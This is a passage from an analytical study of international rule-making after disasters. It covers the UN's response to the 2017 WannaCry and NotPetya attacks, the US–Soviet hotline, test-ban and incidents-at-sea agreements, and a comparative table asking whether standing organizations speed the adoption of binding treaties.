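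Geier spent weeks trying to save the report. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017), the great majority of experts accepted terms for an extra meeting, but some did not. Because the group needed unanimity and its term had ended, it adopted neither the disputed paragraphs nor its advice on notification and assistance. APC, a network of internet rights groups, recounts that the General Assembly adopted only a one-sentence decision that autumn, keeping the subject on its agenda for the next year.

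### Blame, sanctions and stronger national agencies

The US government had already begun to look outside the UN. On 26 June 2017, the day before NotPetya, homeland security adviser Thomas Bossert told a conference in Tel Aviv that it might not be possible to hold violators of the norms to account through the UN. He said the United States would instead work with small groups of like-minded governments and make bilateral agreements (Bossert, 2017, *Remarks by Homeland Security Advisor Thomas P. Bossert at Cyber Week 2017*).

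After both attacks, governments coordinated their public accusations and then imposed penalties. Britain sanctioned Chosun Expo, an organization it accused of supporting the WannaCry attack, according to the NCSC's *UK supports US charges against North Korean cyber actors* (2021). The European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks in July 2020. That October, a US grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers, whose malware had cost just three victims nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

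Such measures can punish an attacker, but they create no general duty for other states. They also had little force against North Korea, which was already under heavy sanctions. Bossert admitted in December 2017 that the United States had little room left to apply pressure.

Governments made more changes domestically than internationally. Britain centralized its response to cyber emergencies. The US Department of Homeland Security said it would go beyond voluntary assistance and intervene directly with companies when necessary.

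In November 2018 a UN General Assembly committee approved competing proposals from Russia and the United States. The Russian proposal, approved by 109 votes to 45, was for a working group open to all members. The US proposal, approved by 139 votes to 11, led to another expert group. Both groups reported by consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. A second working group then met until July 2025.

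### The cybercrime treaty

States did adopt a binding UN treaty on computer crime, but the 2017 attacks probably had little to do with it. Russia had sought a global alternative to the Budapest Convention for years, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted to start drafting one, over the opposition of the United States and the European Union. Russia was also the government accused of NotPetya, which makes it an unlikely sponsor of a treaty responding to that attack. Ransomware did make cybercrime a more pressing problem, and WannaCry may have contributed to that.

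The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, 91 months after WannaCry. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, it needs 40 parties to enter into force.

The convention is far from that number. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 78 signatories in mid-July 2026, including Russia, North Korea, China, Britain and the European Union. Another 17, including India and Canada, had signed by late September, but the database recorded only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three rejected the provision that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. The United States had not signed.

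Even once in force, the treaty would do little about an attack that a government had ordered. It relies on each state to investigate suspects and cooperate with foreign prosecutors, and a government is unlikely to hand over officers who followed its orders.

### The permanent UN forum

The other new institution deals directly with what states do to each other. In 2025 the General Assembly endorsed a permanent forum, usually called the Global Mechanism, to succeed the working group. All UN members can take part. The forum works in five-year cycles, with an annual plenary session and two thematic groups, according to Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organization.

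The UN Global Mechanism on ICT security has started work slowly. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that the first session, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda for the next one or on who should help lead the thematic groups. At the first full plenary, from 20 to 24 July, the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAMIB. The thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December. The forum has adopted no binding rules, and any member can block one because it decides by consensus.

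The attacks may have played a small part in its creation. Wilkinson and colleagues report that some cybersecurity experts saw WannaCry as important context for the UN negotiations. The failure of June 2017 seems to have mattered more, because it led governments to seek a replacement for the expert groups. When Geier set out the options that October, including an open working group and a permanent subcommittee, he named neither attack.

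| Rule or body | Does it address attacks by states? | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | No | Yes | 82 parties in June 2026 |
| UN norms, 2015 | Yes | No | Reaffirmed in 2021 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, 2024 | No | Not yet in force | 3 of 40 ratifications by late September 2026 |
| Global Mechanism, 2025 | Yes | Has adopted no binding rules | Meeting since March 2026 |

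### How well the networks worked

The Chatham House researchers treat WannaCry as a partial success for what they call a networked response. Companies and Britain's recently founded National Cyber Security Centre shared information quickly and informally. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name that worked as an off switch. The Chatham House researchers argue that the crisis was limited enough for experts to coordinate without top-level political negotiation.

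This is a fair account of the emergency itself, although luck played a large part. Bossert said so about the off switch and warned that the next attack might not have one. The official network also failed to reach everyone in time, and some NHS trusts shut down their own systems because they had received no early advice from the centre.

The networks did less to prevent the next attack. NotPetya spread six weeks later, partly through the same software flaw, even though Microsoft had issued a fix in March. Experts could circulate a warning, but they could not force companies to install the update or a government to call off an operation.

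The paper also credits WannaCry with helping to clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits. That norm dates from 2015, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, so the attack did not produce it. Governments may have taken the norm more seriously after the attack disrupted hospitals, but it remained voluntary.

### Would an agency have made a difference?

Wilkinson and colleagues blame the lack of international rules on the lack of an institution with jurisdiction. The timing partly supports them. The expert group had failed just before NotPetya struck, and no other UN body took up its work until 2019. A permanent forum could have met again that autumn and kept the agreed passages on notification and assistance.

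However, UN groups on the subject have met for most of the time since 2019, with staff and earlier texts to work from, and have not produced a binding rule. The lack of a forum therefore explains a delay of about two years much better than it explains the lack of a binding rule. The lack of a draft does not explain that outcome either, because in 2017 states had the 2015 norms to build on, much as they had the IAEA's guidelines after Chernobyl, but this time they left the text voluntary.

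One reason the attacks did not lead to a binding rule is that states carried them out. The Soviet government could admit to an accident at Chernobyl and accept a duty to report the next one. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility, and Russia had a seat in an expert group that needed unanimous agreement. An attack by a state can still lead to a binding rule. ICAO's members quickly adopted one after the Soviet attack on Korean Air Lines flight 007, but everyone soon knew who had fired. Governments can argue for years about the facts of a cyberattack, as they have about the origin of COVID-19.

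The leading powers also had something to lose from binding rules. WannaCry's makers exploited a flaw that became public after hackers stole tools from US intelligence. In The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compares the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military and argues that intelligence agencies should disclose such flaws. A treaty requiring disclosure would have addressed one cause of the attack. But Bossert said the United States kept about 10 per cent of the flaws it found secret for national security, and he defended the practice.

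Russia's repeated calls for a treaty can be reconciled with this explanation, because each government supported rules that would constrain its rivals more than itself. A ban on cyberattacks would do little to constrain a government that could break it and deny having done so, and Russia resisted American efforts to spell out how victims could lawfully respond. The United States preferred to apply existing law, which left it room to retaliate.

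The UN's different results on crime and on state conduct help separate these causes. The technology and most of the governments were the same, and the UN had permanent staff for both subjects. States adopted a binding treaty on crimes by individuals but have kept the rules on their own attacks voluntary. The crime negotiators had one institutional advantage, because UNODC already looked after treaties on organized crime and corruption that could serve as models. But a better model would not have persuaded governments to give up operations they wanted to continue.

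## The Cuban missile crisis and naval incidents: binding agreements with no organization

Between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, though nuclear-armed rivals, concluded three binding agreements on nuclear danger and encounters at sea. No international agency drafted or ran any of them. UN members, by contrast, have failed for years to agree on binding rules for cyberattacks by states. Like the *Titanic* conference of 1914, the US-Soviet agreements count against the strong form of the claim, and two of them were also reached quickly.

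Two binding agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the US government discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. Although the crisis ended without disaster, it alarmed both governments.

### The hotline

The two leaders had no direct line during the crisis, although both governments had already suggested one. According to the official US history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on the hotline, the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union made a similar proposal in July. Both proposals were part of plans for general disarmament, and the Soviet government would not separate its proposal from the rest of its plan.

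On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis, an American working paper suggested that governments could adopt such measures one at a time. American and Soviet representatives signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day.

The memorandum mainly requires each government to keep the link working continuously on its own territory and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. An annex specifies a telegraph line from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side would give the other four sets of teleprinter equipment, so that Moscow could write in Russian and Washington in English. The Soviet Union would pay for the line from Moscow to Helsinki and the United States for the line from Washington to London, and they would share the cost of the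 stretch in between.

The annex did depend on a standing organization in one respect, because the circuits and equipment had to follow the recommendations of two technical committees of the International Telecommunication Union. The two governments could manage without their own standards body partly because this much larger organization had already set the standards.

### The test ban

The second agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, took ten days to negotiate in July 1963, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since October 1958. The hardest problem was underground tests, which are difficult to tell from earthquakes. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how Western governments wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, while Khrushchev suspected the inspectors would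 be spies. The three-power talks ended in January 1962 after 353 meetings, according to Time.

On 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva. The US delegate, Arthur Dean, explained them the next day, as the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) shows:

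- The comprehensive draft banned all tests. It required a 15-member international commission with its own staff, a network of detection stations and teams to carry out on-site inspections.
- The limited draft banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Dean said it "would not require any international verification machinery" and would not take long to negotiate.

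The Soviet government wanted neither. The letters that ended the missile crisis mentioned a new effort on arms control, but the dispute over inspections resumed in December. Khrushchev offered to accept two to four inspections a year, which he believed the Americans had proposed. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces the misunderstanding to two informal conversations held without an interpreter. Dean insisted that he had suggested eight to ten inspections in those conversations. Formal talks with a written record might have prevented the confusion.

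Secret letters between Khrushchev, President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, helped restart the negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Khrushchev accepted an April 1963 proposal to send senior envoys to Moscow. On 10 June Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In early July Khrushchev indicated he would accept a ban that left out underground tests.

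The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. The Soviet side accepted the limited draft of August 1962 except on two points, which the negotiators settled by 17 July. The United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions, and the Soviet Union accepted a clause on withdrawal. The three governments initialled the text on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963, less than a year after the crisis.

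The *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (Centre for International Law, 1963) obliges each party to prevent nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also bans underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the party's own territory. Parties may not help anyone else carry out a prohibited explosion. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The treaty creates no secretariat, inspectors or regular meetings. The three original governments receive other states' ratifications and circulate proposed amendments themselves, and each can veto any amendment.

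### What took the place of an organization

The negotiators of 1963 had much of what an organization normally supplies. They had a finished draft, which two American diplomats, James Goodby and Thomas Pickering, had mostly written in the summer of 1962. In interviews collected by ADST (2016), Goodby recalls going through five versions with the British before showing it to the US Defense Department. The Soviet Union then had a year to study the text. The governments also had scientific advice from experts on both sides, who had been meeting since 1958 to discuss how to detect tests.

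The United States and the Soviet Union also had a forum, the Geneva committee. They jointly proposed it in December 1961, and a committee of the UN General Assembly approved it unanimously, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1218th Meeting* (1961). The Geneva committee opened in March 1962, seven months before the missile crisis. Its members were five NATO countries, five Soviet-led Warsaw Pact countries and eight countries in neither alliance, although France never took its seat. The two superpowers chaired it jointly, and the UN supplied its staff and received its reports, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on Disarmament*.

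Like a standing organization, the committee had members, regular meetings and borrowed staff, and it existed before the crisis. But it was a place to negotiate. It had no founding treaty and, unlike the IMO and ICAO, could not adopt or amend rules.

The committee mattered more for the hotline than for the test ban. The United States submitted its working paper on the hotline to the committee, and the two countries' delegates there completed and signed the memorandum. The committee also discussed the limited test ban, but the leaders revived it through private letters, and their envoys finished it in Moscow without the committee's other members. The two agreements of 1963 therefore show that rivals can make binding rules without an agency, but they are weaker evidence that rivals can do so without any regular forum.

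The missile crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to compromise, but it was not the only reason for the test ban. People around the world had feared radioactive fallout since the 1950s, and Kennedy wanted to discourage more countries, especially China, from developing nuclear weapons. Burr and Montford note that Khrushchev still rejected a limited ban for more than six months after the crisis.

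### Collisions at sea

The third agreement was made without a committee. In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy began operating in all the world's oceans, and its ships harassed American ships by aiming weapons at them, firing flares, shining searchlights and steering dangerously close. American aircraft flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the US Navy, called these encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken".

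On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer collided with the USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. According to the Naval Historical Foundation, one observer had counted fourteen approaches to within 100 yards, two of them within 50 feet. Another Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker* the next day. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested considering whether to let the navy fire in such cases.

The US government instead proposed talks in the spring of 1968. The Soviet government did not accept until 10 November 1970, the day after one of its destroyers collided with the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal* and some of the destroyer's crew died. The naval historian David Winkler, in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), doubts that the collision explains the decision, because no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly. He considers several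 other motives, including the inexperience of the young officers commanding powerful new Soviet ships and the prestige that a direct agreement with the US Navy would bring the Soviet navy.

Delegations led by the two navies met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed of the talks to practical discussions between naval staffs, away from political attention. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether to fix how close ships and aircraft could come to one another, as the Soviet side wanted. The Americans refused, partly because a fixed distance would have made it harder to gather intelligence. The Soviet navy gave way, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972 without fixed distances.

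FAS summarizes the main rules:

- Ships must steer clear of collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in busy sea lanes.
- Ships watching the other side must keep far enough away not to endanger or embarrass the ships they are watching.
- Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Aircraft must take great care when approaching ships and other aircraft.
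- Each side must normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The navies report incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies and meet yearly to review the agreement. After the first review, in 1973, the governments added a protocol banning simulated attacks on civilian ships.

These meetings did some of the work of a secretariat. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of repeatedly harassing the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. A legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said the Soviets had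 stopped some practices after the Americans raised them at a review. The US Navy had in turn changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

Lehman said that by 1985 incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement has not prevented them altogether. According to an article by the U.S. Naval Institute, Russian attack aircraft flew low over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in April 2016, and the reviews have sometimes lapsed for several years.

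| Event | Agreement | Original parties | Months from event to signature | Months from signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline memorandum | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| *Walker* collisions, May 1967 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | 2 | 60 | 0 |

The first two agreements came almost as fast as the nuclear conventions after Chernobyl. The third took five years, but for about half that time the Soviet government ignored the American proposal for talks. An agency might have given the navies a place to meet sooner, but it could not have made the Soviet government attend.

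All three agreements took effect quickly because few governments had to consent. The test ban required ratification by only three governments, the same number as each of the 1986 nuclear conventions.

### Why two or three parties can manage alone

When only two governments negotiate, each has to persuade only the other. They need no voting rules, council elections or minimum number of ratifications. Their own ministries or navies can draft the agreement, and they can change it later by signing another.

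The duties in these agreements were also few and simple. The hotline agreement, the closest precedent among the three for a US–China channel on AI incidents, required governments to do little more than keep the equipment working and deliver messages promptly. The other two mostly prohibited certain actions, and complying with them costs less than rebuilding ferries or reactors.

Each side could also check the other's compliance itself. Atmospheric tests produce fallout that other countries can detect, and Kennedy and Macmillan (1962), in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, said that governments could verify the limited ban without on-site inspections. At sea, a captain can see when a destroyer comes within 50 feet. Both kinds of violation are much easier to trace than cyberattacks. Each side could respond to violations by complaining, resuming its own tests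 or harassing ships again, so both had a reason to comply.

The same governments presented both test-ban drafts on the same day in August 1962. The draft that needed an international commission and inspectors failed, while the one that each power could verify from outside became law within 14 months. Because there were no inspectors whom both sides would accept, the treaty did not cover underground tests. These continued, and Burr and Montford argue that the treaty made them routine. Even with inspectors, a full ban might have failed, because American military leaders also wanted to keep testing.

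### Why the method scales poorly

The number of separate agreements grows quickly as more states take part. Twelve NATO members each signed their own incidents-at-sea agreement with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union*. That was manageable because the Soviet Union was the other party every time. If 100 states wanted the same rules between every pair, they would need 4,950 agreements and would have to amend all of them whenever the rules changed. A single treaty avoids this, but more governments have to agree on its text. More than 20 Pacific countries accepted a common code for encounters at sea, but Marine Link reports that it is not binding.

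A treaty with many parties does not always need an organization. Norman's essay in The Option Space calls the first responses to the missile crisis "narrowly bilateral", which fits the hotline but not the test ban. Britain was an original party to the ban, any state could join, and 116 countries signed it, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The ban could work without a secretariat because most of those countries had no nuclear weapons to test and the prohibition never needed technical updates. But France and China, which wanted to test, stayed out and tested in the atmosphere for years.

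Rules that need regular updating are harder to manage this way. The United States and the Soviet Union needed new agreements to modernize the hotline in 1971, 1984 and 1988. The 1984 agreement added fax machines, which were much faster than the teleprinters and could also send maps and charts. Two governments can renegotiate every decade or so, but almost 200 could hardly do so each time ICAO needed to change an aviation standard.

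The rules for preventing collisions between ships of all countries took more work. An IMCO working group spent several years revising them before a conference in October 1972, according to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The secretariat sent its draft to every invited government months in advance and collected their comments. The revised rules then became the general standard for the American and Soviet navies as well. The American-Soviet agreement could stay short partly because it relied on the detailed navigation rules that IMCO maintained.

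The nuclear powers also relied on an existing agency, the IAEA, when they wanted checks inside many countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which grew partly out of talks that began alongside the test-ban negotiations, uses the agency's safeguards.

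## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

After disasters, states have sometimes adopted binding rules and sometimes failed to, both with a standing organization and without one. The table compares 27 outcomes of 19 events, counting the two offshore blowouts as one event and the two cyberattacks of 2017 as another. It leaves out side agreements, such as the one on ferries in northern Europe, and European Union directives, because the EU can legislate for its members.

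In the column on drafts, "yes" means negotiators had a nearly complete text before the event, and "partly" means they had an older rule, code or proposal to build on. Some of these entries are matters of judgement.

| Event and outcome | Organization | Did its mandate cover the subject? | Draft ready beforehand? | Legal route | Months from event to adoption | Months from adoption to entry into force | Binding result? |
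|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912: first SOLAS | None | – | Partly | Ratification | 21 | 17, disputed | Five ratifications; force disputed |
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967: liability | IMCO | Yes | No | Ratification | 32 | 67 | Yes |
| *Herald of Free Enterprise*, 1987: door indicators | IMO | Yes | No | Opt-out | 13 | 18 | Yes |
| *Herald of Free Enterprise*, 1987: stability of new ferries | IMO | Yes | Partly | Opt-out | 19 | 18 | Yes |
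| *Estonia*, 1994: stability of existing ferries | IMO | Yes | Partly | Opt-out | 14 | 19 | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979: guidelines | IAEA | Yes | Partly | Soft law | 58 and 70 | None | No |
| Chernobyl, 1986: notification | IAEA | Yes | Yes | Ratification | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986: assistance | IAEA | Yes | Yes | Ratification | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986: reactor safety | IAEA | Yes | Partly | Ratification | 98 | 28 | Yes |
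| Fukushima, 2011: action plan and declaration | IAEA | Yes | Partly | Soft law | 6 and 47 | None | No |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983: Article 3 *bis* | ICAO | Yes | No | Ratification | 8 | 173 | Yes |
| Air India 182, 1985: unaccompanied bags | ICAO | Yes | Partly | Opt-out | 6 | 24 | Yes |
| Lockerbie, 1988: security annex | ICAO | Yes | Partly | Opt-out | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Lockerbie, 1988: baggage screening | ICAO | Yes | Partly | Opt-out | 45 | 7 | Yes |
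| Lockerbie, 1988: marking explosives | ICAO | Yes | No | Ratification | 26 | 88 | Yes |
| MH370, 2014: 15-minute tracking | ICAO | Yes | No | Opt-out | About 20 | About 36 | Yes |
| MH370, 2014: distress tracking | ICAO | Yes | No | Opt-out | 24 | 106, to equipment deadline | Yes |
| SARS, 2003: health regulations | WHO | Yes | Partly | Opt-out | 26 | 25 | Yes |
| COVID-19, 2020: amended regulations | WHO | Yes | Partly | Opt-out | 51 | 16 | Yes |
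| COVID-19, 2020: Pandemic Agreement | WHO | Yes | No | Ratification | 62 | Not in force | Not yet |
| Bhopal, 1984: Convention 174 | ILO | Partly | Partly | Ratification | 103 | 42 | Yes, 19 parties |
| Sandoz, 1986: industrial accidents | UNECE | Yes | Partly | Ratification | 65 | 97 | Yes, 43 parties |
| Montara and Deepwater Horizon, 2009–10: liability guidance | IMO | Disputed | Partly | Soft law | No treaty | None | No |
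| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | None | – | Yes | None | None | None | No |
| Missile crisis, 1962: hotline | None | – | Partly | Signature | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Missile crisis, 1962: test ban | None | – | Yes | Ratification | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| *Walker* collisions, 1967: incidents at sea | None | – | No | Signature | 60 | 0 | Yes |

### Whether an organization is enough

An organization with a clear mandate existed at the time of 13 of the 19 events. States adopted binding rules after 11 of those 13, all except Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Four of the other six events led to binding texts, if the *Titanic* convention counts. The difference between the two groups is too small to mean much, because one more binding result among the six would have almost eliminated it.

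The IAEA's record is more informative than these totals because the agency had the mandate and the staff when all three nuclear accidents happened, but its members accepted new legal duties after only one. Organizations have also left known problems alone until a disaster, as the IMO did with ferry doors and the WHO did with its short list of diseases. A standing organization is therefore not enough to produce binding rules, even when a disaster draws attention to its subject.

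States adopted no binding global rule after Three Mile Island, Fukushima, the offshore blowouts or the 2017 cyberattacks. Each time, too many key governments did not want a binding duty. The lack of a suitable organization was never the only obstacle. It came closest to affecting the outcome in the offshore case, where the dispute over the IMO's mandate took up 17 months.

The clearest case of agreed rules failing to become law happened inside a standing organization. IMCO adopted the SOLAS amendments of 1966 to 1973 with the required votes, but they never took effect.

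### Whether an organization is necessary

States adopted four of the agreements in the table without a standing organization, so one is not strictly necessary for making binding rules. A few counterexamples cannot disprove the strong form of the claim, which is only that binding rules are rare without such an organization, but they do show that the claim needs narrowing.

Two of the four agreements had only two parties. Three governments negotiated the test ban, and although it has many parties, its few prohibitions need no updating. Only the 1914 conference tried to write detailed rules for many states without an organization, and just five governments ratified the result.

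States rarely manage without a standing organization when a rule must bind many of them and needs regular revision. Even then it is possible, since governments revised SOLAS twice, though slowly, before IMCO existed. This narrower version of the strong claim fits the cases better.

### Whether the amendment route explains speed better

The raw adoption times do not support the weaker claim, that standing organizations help states adopt binding rules faster after a disaster. The median time from event to adoption was 24 months for the 19 binding texts that states adopted through an organization and 15 months for the four agreements they made without one. This does not show that organizations slow governments down, since two governments setting up a telegraph line had an easier task than 84 agreeing on reactor safety.

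Having a draft ready seems to matter more at this stage. Negotiators had nearly complete drafts of the two 1986 conventions and the test ban, and they finished each within nine months of the event that prompted it. Negotiators finished four other texts as quickly: two changes to an existing aviation annex, a single new article on attacking civil aircraft, and the hotline memorandum. But having a draft doesn't guarantee a binding rule either, as the response to the 2017 cyberattacks shows.

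Once a rule is adopted, how soon it takes effect depends far more on the legal route than on whether an organization exists. The ten opt-out rules in the table took effect after a median of about 18 months, compared with about 55 months for the eight treaties and treaty amendments negotiated through organizations and now in force. All 18 came through an organization, so the existence of one cannot explain the difference.

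The number of governments that must act before a rule takes effect explains part of the remaining variation. Five rules became binding within a year of the event, and only one, the first revision of the aviation security annex after Lockerbie, used an opt-out procedure. The other four needed the consent of just two or three states. The article on civil aircraft, at the other extreme, could not take effect until two thirds of ICAO's members had consented. But a low threshold helps only if governments are willing. The ILO's convention on industrial accidents needed just two ratifications, and those took three and a half years.

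Every opt-out amendment procedure in these cases belongs to a treaty that an organization runs. Somebody has to circulate the proposal, hold the vote and count the objections. None of the four agreements without an organization has such a procedure, so the amendment route and the organization are not really competing explanations.

### The selection objection

All these comparisons face the same objection. States may create organizations mainly in fields where they already find cooperation easy or useful. If so, the same shared interest could produce both an organization and a later treaty, and the organization might contribute little to the treaty.

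*Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) starts from the view that states use formal organizations to achieve their own ends, and identifies two properties that make these organizations useful. The first is centralization, meaning that one permanent body with its own staff manages the common work. The second is independence, the ability to act with some freedom from any one government. The IAEA showed both in 1986, when its staff organized the drafting and its Director General could visit Chernobyl as a neutral outsider.

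Their account explains how an organization could speed up a treaty. But if states create organizations because they expect to benefit, organizations will be most common where treaties were likely anyway. Thompson and Snidal (2011), in *Institutions and order in world politics*, go further and conclude from the historical record that international organization has generally followed deeper changes in relations between states instead of causing them. They also describe the realist view that institutions largely reflect the balance of power.

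The objection applies to procedures as well. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that institutions differ because states want to solve different problems. Governments may therefore accept opt-out amendments only where they expect the amendments to be technical and impose little burden. The health case fits this, since WHO members put the easier changes in the Regulations and left the dispute over vaccines to a treaty. Some of the difference between 18 and 55 months must come from how governments sort issues between procedures.

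#### Comparisons inside one field

Comparisons within a single field can answer part of the objection because they hold the subject, and most of the governments, constant. The best such comparison is SOLAS before and after the 1974 convention. The organization was the same throughout, and most governments had no strong objection to the content of the earlier amendments that never entered into force, since they later ratified a new convention that contained all of it. Those amendments had failed because too few governments completed the paperwork for each one.

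IMO presents the 1974 change to tacit acceptance as a remedy for delay, and members wrote the same kind of procedure into their treaties on collisions (1972) and pollution (1973). However, the governments that agreed to the change may also have become more willing to accept strict rules.

IMO members adopted a safety convention for fishing vessels in 1977, a protocol to it in 1993 and an agreement to put the protocol into effect in 2012. All three depended on ratification. *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) lists the 2012 agreement as still not in force, 44 years after the original convention. Meanwhile, the IMO updated SOLAS every few years. Fishing and merchant fleets have different costs and owners, so procedure is probably not the whole explanation.

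These comparisons show that procedure has an effect of its own, but they do not test what would have happened without an organization. The reasons states founded the organizations offer some evidence on that question. States did not create the IAEA mainly to make reactors safer, or IMCO to settle liability for oil spills, so it is less likely that a common cause led to both the organizations and the later rules. A common cause is still possible, because shipping and nuclear power mattered to powerful governments for many reasons.

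#### Which governments join

It is also hard to tell whether binding rules change what governments do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that governments decide whether to sign a treaty partly by considering whether they will comply, so high compliance may mean only that the treaty required little. Von Stein takes up this argument in *Do treaties constrain or screen?*, re-examining an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for foreign trade. After accounting for which governments had chosen to accept the rule, von Stein found a smaller effect than earlier research had suggested.

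The Swiss proposal after Fukushima fits this pattern, because many of its supporters already had similar laws at home. Opt-out rules screen governments less, because governments that do not object are bound. These rules can reach governments that would never have ratified a treaty, including some that will not or cannot comply. Patchy compliance with ICAO's standards may therefore be partly a result of their wide coverage, and comparing it directly with compliance among the parties to a ratified treaty would be misleading.

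### How an organization can hold rules back

The opposite worry is that a standing organization can weaken or narrow the response to a disaster.

After a disaster, governments tend to adopt rules that fit a standing organization's existing mandate, drafts and procedures. ICAO's response to terrorism covered only aviation, and the first treaties after Chernobyl covered only the two subjects on which the IAEA already had guidelines. Adopting those two treaties quickly let governments say they had acted while binding rules on reactor safety were long delayed, though the guidelines did not cause that delay.

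An organization can help its members avoid stricter rules. If it works by consensus, a few opponents can reduce a binding proposal to a declaration, as they did after Fukushima. It can also end discussion of a subject by issuing guidance, as the IMO's Legal Committee did when Indonesia asked for a liability treaty. In both cases, the opponents avoided a binding duty without having to reject all action.

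The case of cluster bombs allows a comparison between a consensus forum and a separate conference, because states tried both. In October 2006 some governments proposed talks on a binding agreement within a framework convention on conventional weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. Supporters of a ban then negotiated outside the convention and adopted their own treaty on 30 May 2008, 19 months after the proposal. It entered into force in August 2010. The convention's parties later considered a protocol, which critics called much weaker, but failed to adopt it. Leaving the forum produced a stricter rule, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaty.

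#### The decline in new treaties

Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) argue more broadly, in *When Structures Become Shackles*, that the established structures of treaty-making have become too rigid and that governments increasingly work around them. States deposited about 35 new multilateral treaties per decade with the UN Secretary-General from the 1950s to the 1990s, 20 in the following decade, and none from 2011 to 2013.

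One reason they give is that treaties already cover most major subjects and governments are tired of negotiating more. Germany, for instance, instructs its ministries to check whether a non-binding text would do before they prepare a treaty. Another reason is that technical knowledge changes faster than treaties can. Formal organizations have adapted by producing more soft law themselves. The WHO's members carry out their tobacco convention largely through voluntary guidelines, and they dealt with diet in 2004 and alcohol in 2010 through non-binding strategies.

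The later cases in the table are consistent with this decline. Six of the events happened after 2000, and no new global treaty that needed ratification has yet taken effect in response to any of them. States did adopt binding global rules on health and aircraft tracking in response, and those now in force all came through opt-out procedures.

The treaty count, however, covers only new treaties, not the amendments and annexes through which the IMO and ICAO make most of their rules. When Pauwelyn and colleagues include amendments, protocols and annexes to treaties deposited with the Secretary-General, the fall is smaller, from 109 entries in the 1990s to 77 in the 2000s. They also mention tacit acceptance at the IMO as an example of an organization learning from its difficulties. The decline is therefore stronger evidence against relying on new treaties than against standing organizations.

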